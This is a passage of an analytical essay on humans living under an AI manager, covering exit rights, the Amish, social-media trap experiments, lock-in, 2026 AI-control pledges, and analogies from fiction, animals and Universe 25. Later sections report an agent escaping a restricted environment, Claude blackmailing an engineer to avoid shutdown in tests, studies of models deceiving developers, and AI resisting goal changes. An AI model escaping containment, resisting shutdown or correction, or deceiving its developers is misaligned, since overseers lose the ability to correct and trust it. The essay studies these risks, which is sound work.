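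A well-meaning manager could remove most of these obstacles. It could publish honest accounts of other communities, set land aside and pay people to try living there. But residents most need to be able to leave when the manager is not well-meaning, and by then it could withdraw the land and the payments. The option to leave protects people better if the manager doesn't control some of the things they need in order to use it.

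### How the Amish choose their technology

The Amish, a Christian group with around 400,000 members in North America, show that a community can live inside a modern economy and refuse much of what it sells. Each church district has perhaps 20 to 40 families and follows a set of mostly unwritten rules, which its baptised members reaffirm before communion twice a year. The Amish judge a device by what it will do to the family and the church rather than rejecting technology as such, and their decisions differ from district to district.

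Around 1910, Amish leaders in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, banned telephones from the home because they feared calls would replace visits. They later tolerated shared telephones in small sheds at the end of a lane. Most Amish people are allowed to ride in a neighbour's car but not to own one. Some Amish workshops run power tools on compressed air to avoid connecting to the electricity grid.

Because the whole district decides, no family has to give up the telephone while its neighbours keep theirs. A household that refused a telephone alone would miss invitations and news, but where nobody has one, people still walk over and talk.

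Donald Kraybill, Karen Johnson-Weiner and Steven Nolt estimate in *The Amish* (2013) that about 85% of Amish young people join the church as adults. From about 16, they have several years of greater freedom before they decide whether to be baptised. People who leave before baptism usually keep in touch with their families, but those who leave afterwards face shunning, which can mean that relatives won't eat at the same table as them.

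This retention rate is impressive, but the community has shaped what its young people want as thoroughly as many managers would. Amish schooling ends at about 14, which the US Supreme Court permitted in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because the court had heard from only one of the children about what they wanted. Someone who leaves at 19 has no high-school diploma and may know few outsiders. Stricter Amish groups also tend to keep more of their young people, perhaps because they inspire more loyalty or because their members would find the outside world harder to enter.

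The Amish also depend on the society they decline to join. Outsiders buy their furniture and treat them in hospital, and those who leave can find work in the next town. A community that wanted to live without an AI manager might do well in the same way, as long as the manager let it have land and had some reason to trade with it.

### When nobody wants to leave alone

Most people have no church district to decide with them. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students that measured how much TikTok and Instagram users lose by having to decide alone.

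The researchers first asked how much money students would need to switch off their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. To encourage honest answers, they said that a computer might later pick a random sum, and that a student would be offered it only if it was at least as much as they had asked for. Students who exaggerated could therefore miss a deal they would have liked. The researchers then asked about a mass switch-off, which they promised to carry out if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university.

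| Choice over four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| Leave after other participants have also received an offer to leave | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| Have all participants leave, themselves included | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Share who would pay for all to leave | 60% | 46% |

The amounts are averages. The same person can want $55 to leave and be willing to pay $24 for everyone to leave, because leaving alone and everyone leaving are different alternatives to staying on the platform. Let u(1, X) be how well off a student is on the platform when a share X of other students use it, and u(0, X) how well off they are without it. Life when nobody uses the platform, u(0, 0), is set at zero. A student thinking about leaving alone compares u(1, X) with u(0, X), while one thinking about everyone leaving compares u(1, X) with zero.

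For the average TikTok user, u(1, X) is about −$24. The difference between staying and leaving alone is $55, so u(0, X) is about −$79. TikTok makes this user $24 worse off, but they stay because being the only one without it would be worse. The same calculation for Instagram gives −$6 on the platform and −$53 off it. These figures are rough, since the mass switch-off would have left other people online, but they show why people's choices about leaving alone do not reveal what they want. Someone who knew only that 92% of TikTok users demanded money to leave would conclude that they were glad to have it.

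A later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports that 83% of students who did not use TikTok would also pay for the others to leave. Among users who stayed on a platform they wished did not exist, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. By contrast, only 5% of students wanted a world without map apps, which people can use without caring who else has one.

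The students may not be typical even of other students, because only 57% of those who started the TikTok survey and 46% of those who started the Instagram one agreed to take part in the switch-off study. On average, participants thought the mass Instagram switch-off had about a 45% chance of happening, though those who thought it more likely were willing to pay more. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, so some of the 60% may have wanted a month's break from it rather than a permanent end to it.

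Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can gain customers by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Apple's iPhone, for instance, shows messages from other phones in green bubbles, which some teenagers find embarrassing. A manager could likewise keep its residents without improving their lives, by making life outside lonelier.

O'Shei (2026), in *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, describes the same trap. Programmers are free to refuse AI tools, he argues, but those who do will be outperformed by their colleagues and "will be fired." He offers no figures, and the prediction is surely too strong as a general rule. But the pressure he describes would exist even if every programmer in a company preferred that nobody use the tools.

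A vote can be a better guide to what people want than the number who leave, because each voter chooses for everyone. But the result also binds people who like things as they are. Forty per cent of the TikTok users would not have paid for a mass switch-off, and a ban would have taken away something many of them enjoy.

### Correcting or replacing the manager

People who stay may be able to correct the manager by changing its goals or repairing its mistakes without replacing it. Somebody has to notice the mistake, and the manager has to accept the change. A system that is certain of its goals has a reason to resist, because the change would make it do worse by its own standards.

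Replacement is harder because something else has to take over at once. A city unhappy with its water company can hire a competitor, but residents who depend on a single manager for food and water can't switch it off while they look for another. They could keep a second system running a tenth of all services, ready to expand. This would be somewhat less efficient, and both Tegmark's benevolent dictator and his gatekeeper would forbid it if the second system were a superintelligence.

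Residents will also find it difficult to know whether they can replace a manager until somebody tries. The political scientist Adam Przeworski defined democracy as "a system in which parties lose elections", and people learn that they live in such a system when a defeated government hands over power. If a manager is good, nobody wants to replace it, so the residents may not find out for centuries whether they could. Regularly practising a handover, such as by letting the second system run a region for a month each year, would give them better evidence than a promise.

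Lock-in means that nobody can replace the present values or rulers. Past attempts have usually failed. China's First Emperor planned for his dynasty to last ten thousand generations, but it collapsed about fifteen years after he founded it. Rulers die, their successors want other things, and officials disobey. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could remove these weaknesses. An institution can store an exact record of its goals on computers, compare copies to correct errors, and assign AI systems that share the goals to enforce them. They think such an institution could last for millions of years or more if it had no serious outside rival.

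A benevolent manager that people can never replace carries a different risk from one they can replace. Suppose, with invented figures, that a century under a good manager is worth 10 points, a century under a bad one is worth -10, and any manager people choose has a 10% chance of being bad. If they choose only once, the expected total over ten centuries is 80 points, but there is a 1 in 10 chance that all ten centuries are bad. If they choose again at random every century, the expected total is still 80, but the chance of ten bad centuries falls to 1 in 10 billion. If they keep a good manager and replace only bad ones, the expected total rises to about 98.

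### The case for making a good arrangement permanent

The last calculation assumes that people can always get rid of a bad manager. If some bad managers can make themselves permanent, keeping the choice open is risky too. Suppose that each century of keeping it open carries a 2% chance that somebody installs a permanent tyranny (again an invented figure). After ten centuries, the risk is about 18%, which is higher than the 10% risk of choosing once and for all. People who already live under a manager they have good reason to trust might sensibly decide to make that arrangement permanent.

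A society could also make only part of the arrangement permanent. The German constitution already forbids any amendment that would weaken its protection of human dignity, and few people would object to a permanent ban on slavery. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which a society may have to lock in some institutions, such as free speech, to keep its values open to change.

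N. K. Jemisin's story *The Ones Who Stay and Fight* (2018), a reply to Le Guin, shows how far such protection might go. The city of Um-Helat treats everyone as equally valuable. Its people are forbidden to learn about our world, and when a man secretly learns about it and comes to believe that some people matter less than others, officials kill him. A reader can share all of the city's values and still doubt that they need this much protection. The officials also have no way to discover any mistakes the city makes, because they treat the outside ideas that might reveal them as an infection.

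Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford where MacAskill works, has looked for ways to avoid both dangers. In the essay series *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill argues that a society could be rich, peaceful and popular and still miss most of the value it might have had because of a single moral mistake. Many past societies thought well of themselves while they kept slaves, and a future one might mistreat digital minds without noticing. He therefore wants to delay irreversible decisions where possible and make early agreements temporary, so that they lapse unless renewed. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar address a more immediate threat and recommend checking AI systems for secret loyalties that could help a small group seize power.

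In 2026, MacAskill developed the idea of "viatopia", a condition from which society can reach an excellent future without yet knowing what that future is. Similarly, a teenager can finish school and stay out of prison before choosing a career. MacAskill thinks viatopia would probably have a very low risk of catastrophe, room for many moral views, and careful ways of making major decisions.

Postponing the choice about managed life appeals to people who disagree about it. But someone has to stop impatient groups from making permanent changes in the meantime, and an authority strong enough to do that worldwide could itself become permanent. Options can also disappear in practice while the law still protects them. If two generations grow up with wants shaped to fit what one system supplies, they may never think of replacing it, even if they are free to.

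### The pledges of November 2026

Several powerful people promised in November 2026 that humans would stay in control of AI. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told the New York Times on 18 November that control could pass to AI by accident or by design. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, both think giving up control would be a "terrible idea", though they differ on the risks and safeguards.

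In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading AI company should make the same commitment. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is far beyond our understanding. This is an unusual concession for an AI company, because it means that even a benevolent AI manager could be unacceptable.

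Under one proposal, companies would agree to limit how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and the suggested measure is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

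Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh. A speed limit that the authorities raise when the road improves is still a limit, as long as drivers don't set it themselves. By its own account, OpenAI also stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September because an agent had broken out of a restricted environment, and this cost it ground against competitors. So the company has accepted a disadvantage for safety at least once, but it chose and ended the pause itself, which is different from being held to an enforceable limit.

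The pledge also does not define control. A minister who approves AI drafts without reading them is still formally in control, and "humanity" could keep control of AI through a handful of executives whom nobody else could replace. The statement names competition between companies as a safeguard against concentrated power, but competition also pushes each company to move faster than it would like.

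The US and Chinese governments made weaker statements. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent did not say what makes an action major or how much a person has to do to be involved, so an officer with ten seconds to approve a list of targets might count.

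By contrast, China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate so that AI always remains "under human control", but presents this as his view rather than something both leaders accepted. At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

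Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results of the two governments' September summit, including a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. These could help prevent an accidental war. Neither account of the Shenzhen talks specifies which humans should have control or how anyone could remove them. A state in which a single official approved every air strike and every benefit payment could be consistent with both accounts, even if its citizens could neither vote that official out nor emigrate.

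## Where comparisons with fiction, animals and history mislead

Nobody has lived under a superintelligent manager, so people who argue about it have to reason by comparison with things like a novel, an Amish district or a well-kept dog. They can easily pick a comparison that supports what they already believe. But some comparisons are much better than others, and a few questions are enough to tell most of the good ones from the bad.

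### How an analogy supports a conclusion

An analogical argument cites accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that they are alike in some further way (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, 2013). Counting the similarities doesn't help much in judging such an argument. Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009) proposes that a good analogical argument must state a clear relationship that can be generalised. In practice, this means identifying what produces the result in the first case and checking that the second case has it too.

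In a mining town where one company owns the houses and the shop, miners can win a strike because the company needs them to dig coal. A managed society may resemble the town in housing and shopping, but if machines do the digging, we can't judge from that resemblance whether a strike would work.

Analogies can also be used just to suggest ideas, which requires a lower standard than proof. In *A causal approach to analogy*, Pietsch distinguishes analogies used for prediction from those that supply concepts. A novel can be an excellent source of concepts even if it is useless for prediction.

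### Four tests

The table applies four tests to some popular comparisons, with present-day AI in the last row.

| Comparison | Does the manager need the people? | One manager or several? | Who formed their wants? | Can anyone correct the manager? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Brave New World* | Yes, as workers and consumers | One world state | The state, from before birth | Only the Controllers |
| *The Machine Stops* | Only a few, for repairs | One machine | Life in the rooms | Nobody, by the end |
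| The Culture | No | Many Minds, which mostly cooperate | Upbringing, language and the Minds | Voters on some matters, other Minds on the rest |
| Pets | For company, rarely for work | Many owners, but one for each animal | Breeders and owners | Other people, through the law |
| Oil-state citizens | Hardly as workers, but rulers fear revolt | One ruler, with other states nearby | Family, religion, schools and the state | Rarely |
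| AI in 2026 | Yes, though perhaps not for long | Several companies and states | Mostly other people | Developers and governments, so far |

A comparison that fails one test still supports the conclusions that don't depend on the feature tested. In Forster's "The Machine Stops", for example, people grow weak because they stop using their muscles and skills, which would happen whether or not the Machine needed them.

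The first test matters most for *Brave New World*. Huxley's rulers grow Deltas because they have factory jobs for them, and keep them cheerful because miserable workers cause trouble. Mond may also value happiness for its own sake, but he never has to choose between happiness and production, whereas owners of capable AI might. A world state with good robots would have no practical reason to give babies electric shocks, hand out soma or grow Deltas at all. The novel is therefore a poor guide to how such owners would treat people they don't need, and it could be too gloomy or too cheerful.

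The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, after cars and tractors had replaced them. Many of those that remained were riding horses, which probably had easier lives than plough horses. So losing their usefulness reduced their numbers more than it worsened their treatment. The comparison with people is limited because owners decide how many foals to breed, whereas people can have children without asking anyone, own property and vote.

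### What the authors were attacking

Huxley was thinking of Henry Ford when he wrote Brave New World. People in the novel count the years from the first Model T, in 1908, and cut the tops off crosses to make Ts. Ford's company managed its workers closely. In 1913, so many left that it had to hire almost four people for every job. Ford needed workers to stay, so the next year the company roughly doubled pay to five dollars a day for men who met its standards, and sent inspectors to their homes to ask about drinking and savings.

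Huxley's other target was H. G. Wells, who had written several novels about rational, well-run future societies. In a 1931 letter, Huxley described his book as being about "the horror of the Wellsian Utopia". Forster likewise called *The Machine Stops* a reaction to "one of the earlier heavens of H. G. Wells". Vonnegut had General Electric's automated machine tools in mind when he wrote *Player Piano*, but he admitted taking the plot from *Brave New World*.

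Forster, Huxley and Vonnegut all wrote against managed life, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because their books are not independent. Forster and Huxley were both replying to Wells, and Vonnegut borrowed from Huxley.

Knowing what Huxley was satirizing also helps show which parts of *Brave New World* have dated. Ford's assembly line needed identical parts and identical movements, so Huxley put batches of identical twins at identical machines. An AI manager could treat every person differently, which makes uniformity one of the less likely dangers. Huxley's citizens also learn to want whatever the factories sell, an idea he took from advertising and one that has dated much less.

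### Yudkowsky on fictional evidence

When Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to talk to people about advanced AI, more than half of them immediately brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he argues that this is a mistake even if nobody believes the films.

A novelist has to commit to one version of events, while a forecaster can assign probabilities to several. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which a man enters an alien spaceship holding a titanium sword "with 30% probability", a crowbar with 20% and a mysterious black disc with 45%. A novel therefore combines many guesses. *Brave New World* requires bottled babies, castes, a single world state, sleep-teaching and a nearly harmless drug. If each had a 50% chance given the others, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of all five would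 be about 3%.

His deeper objection is that people start by discussing a specific scenario without enough evidence to single it out. Evidence can be measured in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities, so singling out one possibility among about 10³⁰ takes 100 bits. Someone who begins by asking whether machines will keep us in capsules has jumped to a 100-bit claim without the 98 bits needed to make it worth discussing. This is the same mistake a detective would make by picking a name from the phone book and asking whether that person had done the burglary. Meanwhile, nobody asks what other kinds of AI are possible.

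Yudkowsky noticed that people treat films almost like history. Viewers of *The Terminator* talk as though its nuclear war had happened on some other planet, though they didn't hide in shelters on the day the film gave for it. He caught himself doing the same when somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about the abilities of a man who didn't exist. He accepts that Vinge's portrayal might count as some evidence if it reflected Vinge's best forecast.

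Many writers of such stories would reply that they were not forecasting. Ursula K. Le Guin wrote in 1976 that science fiction is descriptive, not predictive. On this view, a story can show how something might work or help readers find out what they value, as Nozick's experience machine does. *The Machine Stops* suggests that people who get used to a fault stop reporting it. That could be true even if people never live underground, as they do in the story, and a hospital could test it by checking whether staff report fewer faults the longer they have used a system.

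This defence holds as long as somebody checks the mechanism, because in a story the author decides whether it works, just as Huxley decided how his Irish workers would react to a four-hour day. Yudkowsky thinks the worst effect of other people's stories is that they stop us imagining anything else, and that complaint still applies. Forster, Huxley and Vonnegut never described a program that changes people's tastes simply because it is learning to please them, so a reader who looked only for soma and sirens could easily miss one.

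### Why so many of these societies fail

Novels need something to go wrong, so even Banks, who liked the Culture, set most of his plots at its edges, where Contact's agents get into danger. Yudkowsky quotes Nick Bostrom's remark that we never see films in which humankind dies out without warning, because it "wouldn't be much fun to watch".

An example with invented figures shows how much this could distort readers' impressions. Of 100 possible managed societies, 80 go well and 20 go badly. Novelists write about half of the bad ones but only one in twenty of the good ones. Readers then get ten dystopias and four utopias, so 71% of the societies they read about fail, compared with 20% of the possible ones. Novelists probably also leave out mildly disappointing societies, where public services work well but people are somewhat bored.

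Advocates have the opposite bias. Skinner wrote *Walden Two* to recommend a programme, and very little goes wrong in it.

### Pets, zoos and monkeys

Pets are the most comforting animal comparison, but a misleading one. A family dog gets food, medical care and affection without doing any work, and seems happy. But its owner wants its company, a kind of need that an AI manager might not have. Affection doesn't guarantee good treatment either. People who love flat-faced dogs have bred pugs that often struggle to breathe. When an owner is cruel, other people who are as powerful as the owner can step in, but someone living under a single superintelligent manager would have nobody that powerful to help them.

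Breeding can quickly change what animals want. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment in which he bred only the tamest farm foxes. After ten generations, about 18% of the pups eagerly sought human contact, and after twenty, about 35%. But ten human generations would take some 250 years, and a manager could change what people want much sooner through upbringing or recommendations. The result may fairly be called domestication, but breeding probably wouldn't be the cause.

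Evidence from zoos is mixed. Tidière and colleagues (2016) compared more than fifty mammal species and found that over 80% lived longer in zoos than in the wild. Elephants did badly in zoos, however. Clubb and colleagues (2008) reported a median lifespan of about 17 years for female African elephants born in zoos, compared with 56 in a Kenyan national park, excluding deaths caused by people. Asian elephants working in the Burmese timber industry lived more than twice as long as those born in zoos, though work may not explain the difference, since the timber elephants also roamed the forest at night. These results suggest that animals benefit from being looked after when their keepers understand their needs. People have an advantage over animals because they can tell an AI manager what is wrong, but this helps only if the manager responds and hasn't conditioned them to accept the problem.

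Writers on disempowerment sometimes compare humans living with superintelligence to monkeys or gorillas living with humans. Bostrom points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on us than on them. About 60% of primate species are at risk of extinction, mainly because people hunt them for meat or want their forests for farms and timber. Hardly anyone set out to destroy these species. The comparison is sound in showing that harm can occur without intent, because this requires only that one side be far more capable and have other uses for the land.

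Competition among human groups has not helped monkeys, because the groups compete for land and not for monkeys. Rival AI companies will likewise protect people only while they need them as customers, workers or voters.

Comparing people under advanced AI to monkeys under humans shows what it is like to have lost power to a more capable species, but it doesn't help predict whether people will lose power. AI developers build their systems and can still, to some extent, train them, read their plans and switch them off. Monkeys never had any of this control over humans.

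### Universe 25

People who think that comfort ruins societies often cite an experiment with mice. *Death Squared* (Calhoun, 1973) describes Universe 25, a square metal pen, 2.57 metres on each side, that Calhoun built at the US National Institute of Mental Health. The mice had unlimited food, water and nesting paper, a mild climate and no predators. The pen had 256 nest boxes, each with room for 15 mice, so shelter should not have run short until there were 3,840 mice. Water would have been enough for 6,144 and food for 9,500.

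| Day | Mice | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Four pairs enter the pen in July 1968 |
| 104 | – | The first litters are born |
| 315 | 620 | The fastest growth ends |
| 560 | 2,200 | The population peaks |
| 600 | – | The last mice to survive weaning are born |
| 1,444 | 122 | The survivors are too old to breed |
| 1,780 | 0 | Projected death of the last male |

By day 315, fourteen social groups with 150 adults held the best places, and 470 younger mice were growing up. In the wild, mice that failed to find a place would have left, but in the pen the defeated males gathered on the floor and bit one another. Dominant males wore themselves out defending their territory, so nursing females took over the fighting and began to attack and abandon their own young. Many mice born later never learned to court or fight. Calhoun called the males among them "the beautiful ones" because they had no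 scars and only ate, slept and groomed. His colleague Halsey Marsden moved some of the later mice to uncrowded pens, but they hardly bred there either.

Calhoun described this as the result of removing the usual causes of death, and he thought it could happen to humans. The first cause on his list was emigration, which he prevented with walls too high to climb. At the peak, the pen held about 330 mice per square metre of floor. According to Cabinet (2011), space was the only thing in short supply. The mice had just as much food when their numbers were doubling every 55 days, so abundance alone can't explain why they later stopped breeding. To separate the effects of abundance from those of confinement, Calhoun would have needed a second pen with the same food and a way out.

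Distillations' *Mouse Heaven or Mouse Hell?* (2022) points out that most of the mice faced far more competition than they would have in the wild. They therefore did not grow weak from a lack of challenge. The fall in mouse births also differs from the fall in rich countries, where people have fewer children but very few of those children die.

The result may not even be typical of crowded mice. In *Does Mouse Utopia Exist?*, the writer Gwern Branwen found only two partial replications by other researchers. Kessler (1966) put four strains of mice together and reached an even higher density. Many young died and few females became pregnant, but the populations stabilised, and behaviour returned to normal when mice moved to less crowded places. Hammock (1971) used another strain, and in the main experiment the population stopped growing long before the mice were crowded. When some mice were removed,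 the rest bred until they had replaced them.

Branwen suspects that disease or harmful mutations may have caused the collapse. He overstates his case when he says nobody checked for disease. Calhoun took mice from a carefully screened colony and had bacterial cultures made when the pen was fullest, but those cultures would not have revealed a virus. Mutations seem to me a less likely cause than crowding or illness, since laboratories have bred the same strain for many generations without it dying out.

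Calhoun also ran Universe 25 only once. Gwizdałła and Duś (2026), in *The Calhoun Experiment Study by Means of Agent-Based Modeling*, tried to reproduce it on a computer and found that much of the necessary data was missing. Runs with identical settings produced very different populations, and only a few dozen out of thousands came close to Calhoun's figures for day 315. They could reproduce the later decline, but they had programmed the simulated mice to become permanently less fertile once the pen was crowded. The simulation therefore shows only that Calhoun's explanation could work.

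According to Distillations, people have used Calhoun's mice to warn against overpopulation, cities, the welfare state, inequality and the loss of traditional sex roles. Calhoun himself emphasised the shortage of social roles, which is the most relevant interpretation for a society that no longer needs people's work. But the experiment with Rohingya refugees is much better evidence, because it studied people and compared giving them work with giving them cash.

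### What stories do to their readers

A story can influence the future without predicting it. In three experiments, Calvert Jones and Celia Paris (2018) found that people shown extracts from dystopian fiction, including *The Hunger Games* and *Divergent*, were about eight percentage points more likely than a comparison group to say that radical acts such as violent protest could be justified. Scenes from a violent action film did not have the same effect, so the story's politics seems to matter more than the fighting.

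The researchers asked for opinions soon afterwards, and opinions that shift after an hour may shift back. Still, people who have read many books about cruel governments may be more willing to resist a manager, even one that treats them well. They may also be slow to recognise a manager that does harm without visible cruelty.

### What stories do to AI models

AI models learn from text that includes many stories about AI. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that tales of machines that want to survive and manipulate people reveal more about us than about language models. That may be true of the tales' origins, but researchers have begun to find that such material also affects the models.

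*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model to recall decisions by fictional robots and AIs in 824 works and suggest alternatives. Three people then judged 264 of the possible answers to 51 dilemmas. On the answers where all three agreed, the fictional machines' choices matched human judgement only 21.2% of the time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched it 79.4% of the time, and up to 95.8% when given a written set of rules.

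This is decent evidence that science fiction villains are a poor description of what models say is right. It is much weaker evidence about what models do, because a model can recognise a good answer without acting on it. When the researchers told the model to swap good and bad, its score without rules fell to 23.3%. One set of rules that reached 95.8% was an amended version of Asimov's Three Laws. Williamson's humanoids would also have refused to launch a nuclear strike, but they would then have stopped everyone from driving.

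Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the influence of such text directly. They trained small language models from scratch on the same general material but varied the text about AI. The models then chose between a safe action and a harmful one, such as deceiving their developers, in thousands of short scenarios.

| Training text | Harmful choices, topics covered by the added texts | Harmful choices, other topics |
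|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Texts about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Texts about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding texts about good AI improved the models' behavior far more than adding texts about bad AI worsened it. After further training of the kind companies give to chatbots, the model that had read extra texts about bad AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary web text. So it would be premature to ask novelists to stop writing about computers that kill people. The added texts included invented research papers and news articles as well as stories, and the results don't separate the effect of fiction. The models were far weaker than current ones and only answered multiple-choice questions.

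Anthropic has found something similar in its own models. In earlier tests, Claude sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and followed a pattern for AI characters that it most likely learned from science fiction. Training models on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories had anything to do with blackmail.

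The evidence that new stories reduce bad behaviour is stronger than the evidence that science fiction caused it. Nobody removed science fiction from the training data to see whether the blackmail stopped, and new stories could improve a model's behaviour regardless of what caused the problem. Training on conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas also reduced bad behaviour sharply, with much less text. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, nevertheless takes the finding as a reason to improve the stories that machines learn from.

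Anyone who trains a model on stories about good AI characters will have to decide what a good AI character does. A story about a wise machine that gently arranges everyone's life could easily count as a positive example. The tests mostly look for blackmail, deceit and sabotage, which are what machines do in thrillers, so they might not detect a model that had learned from kindly fictional guardians to overrule people for their own good.
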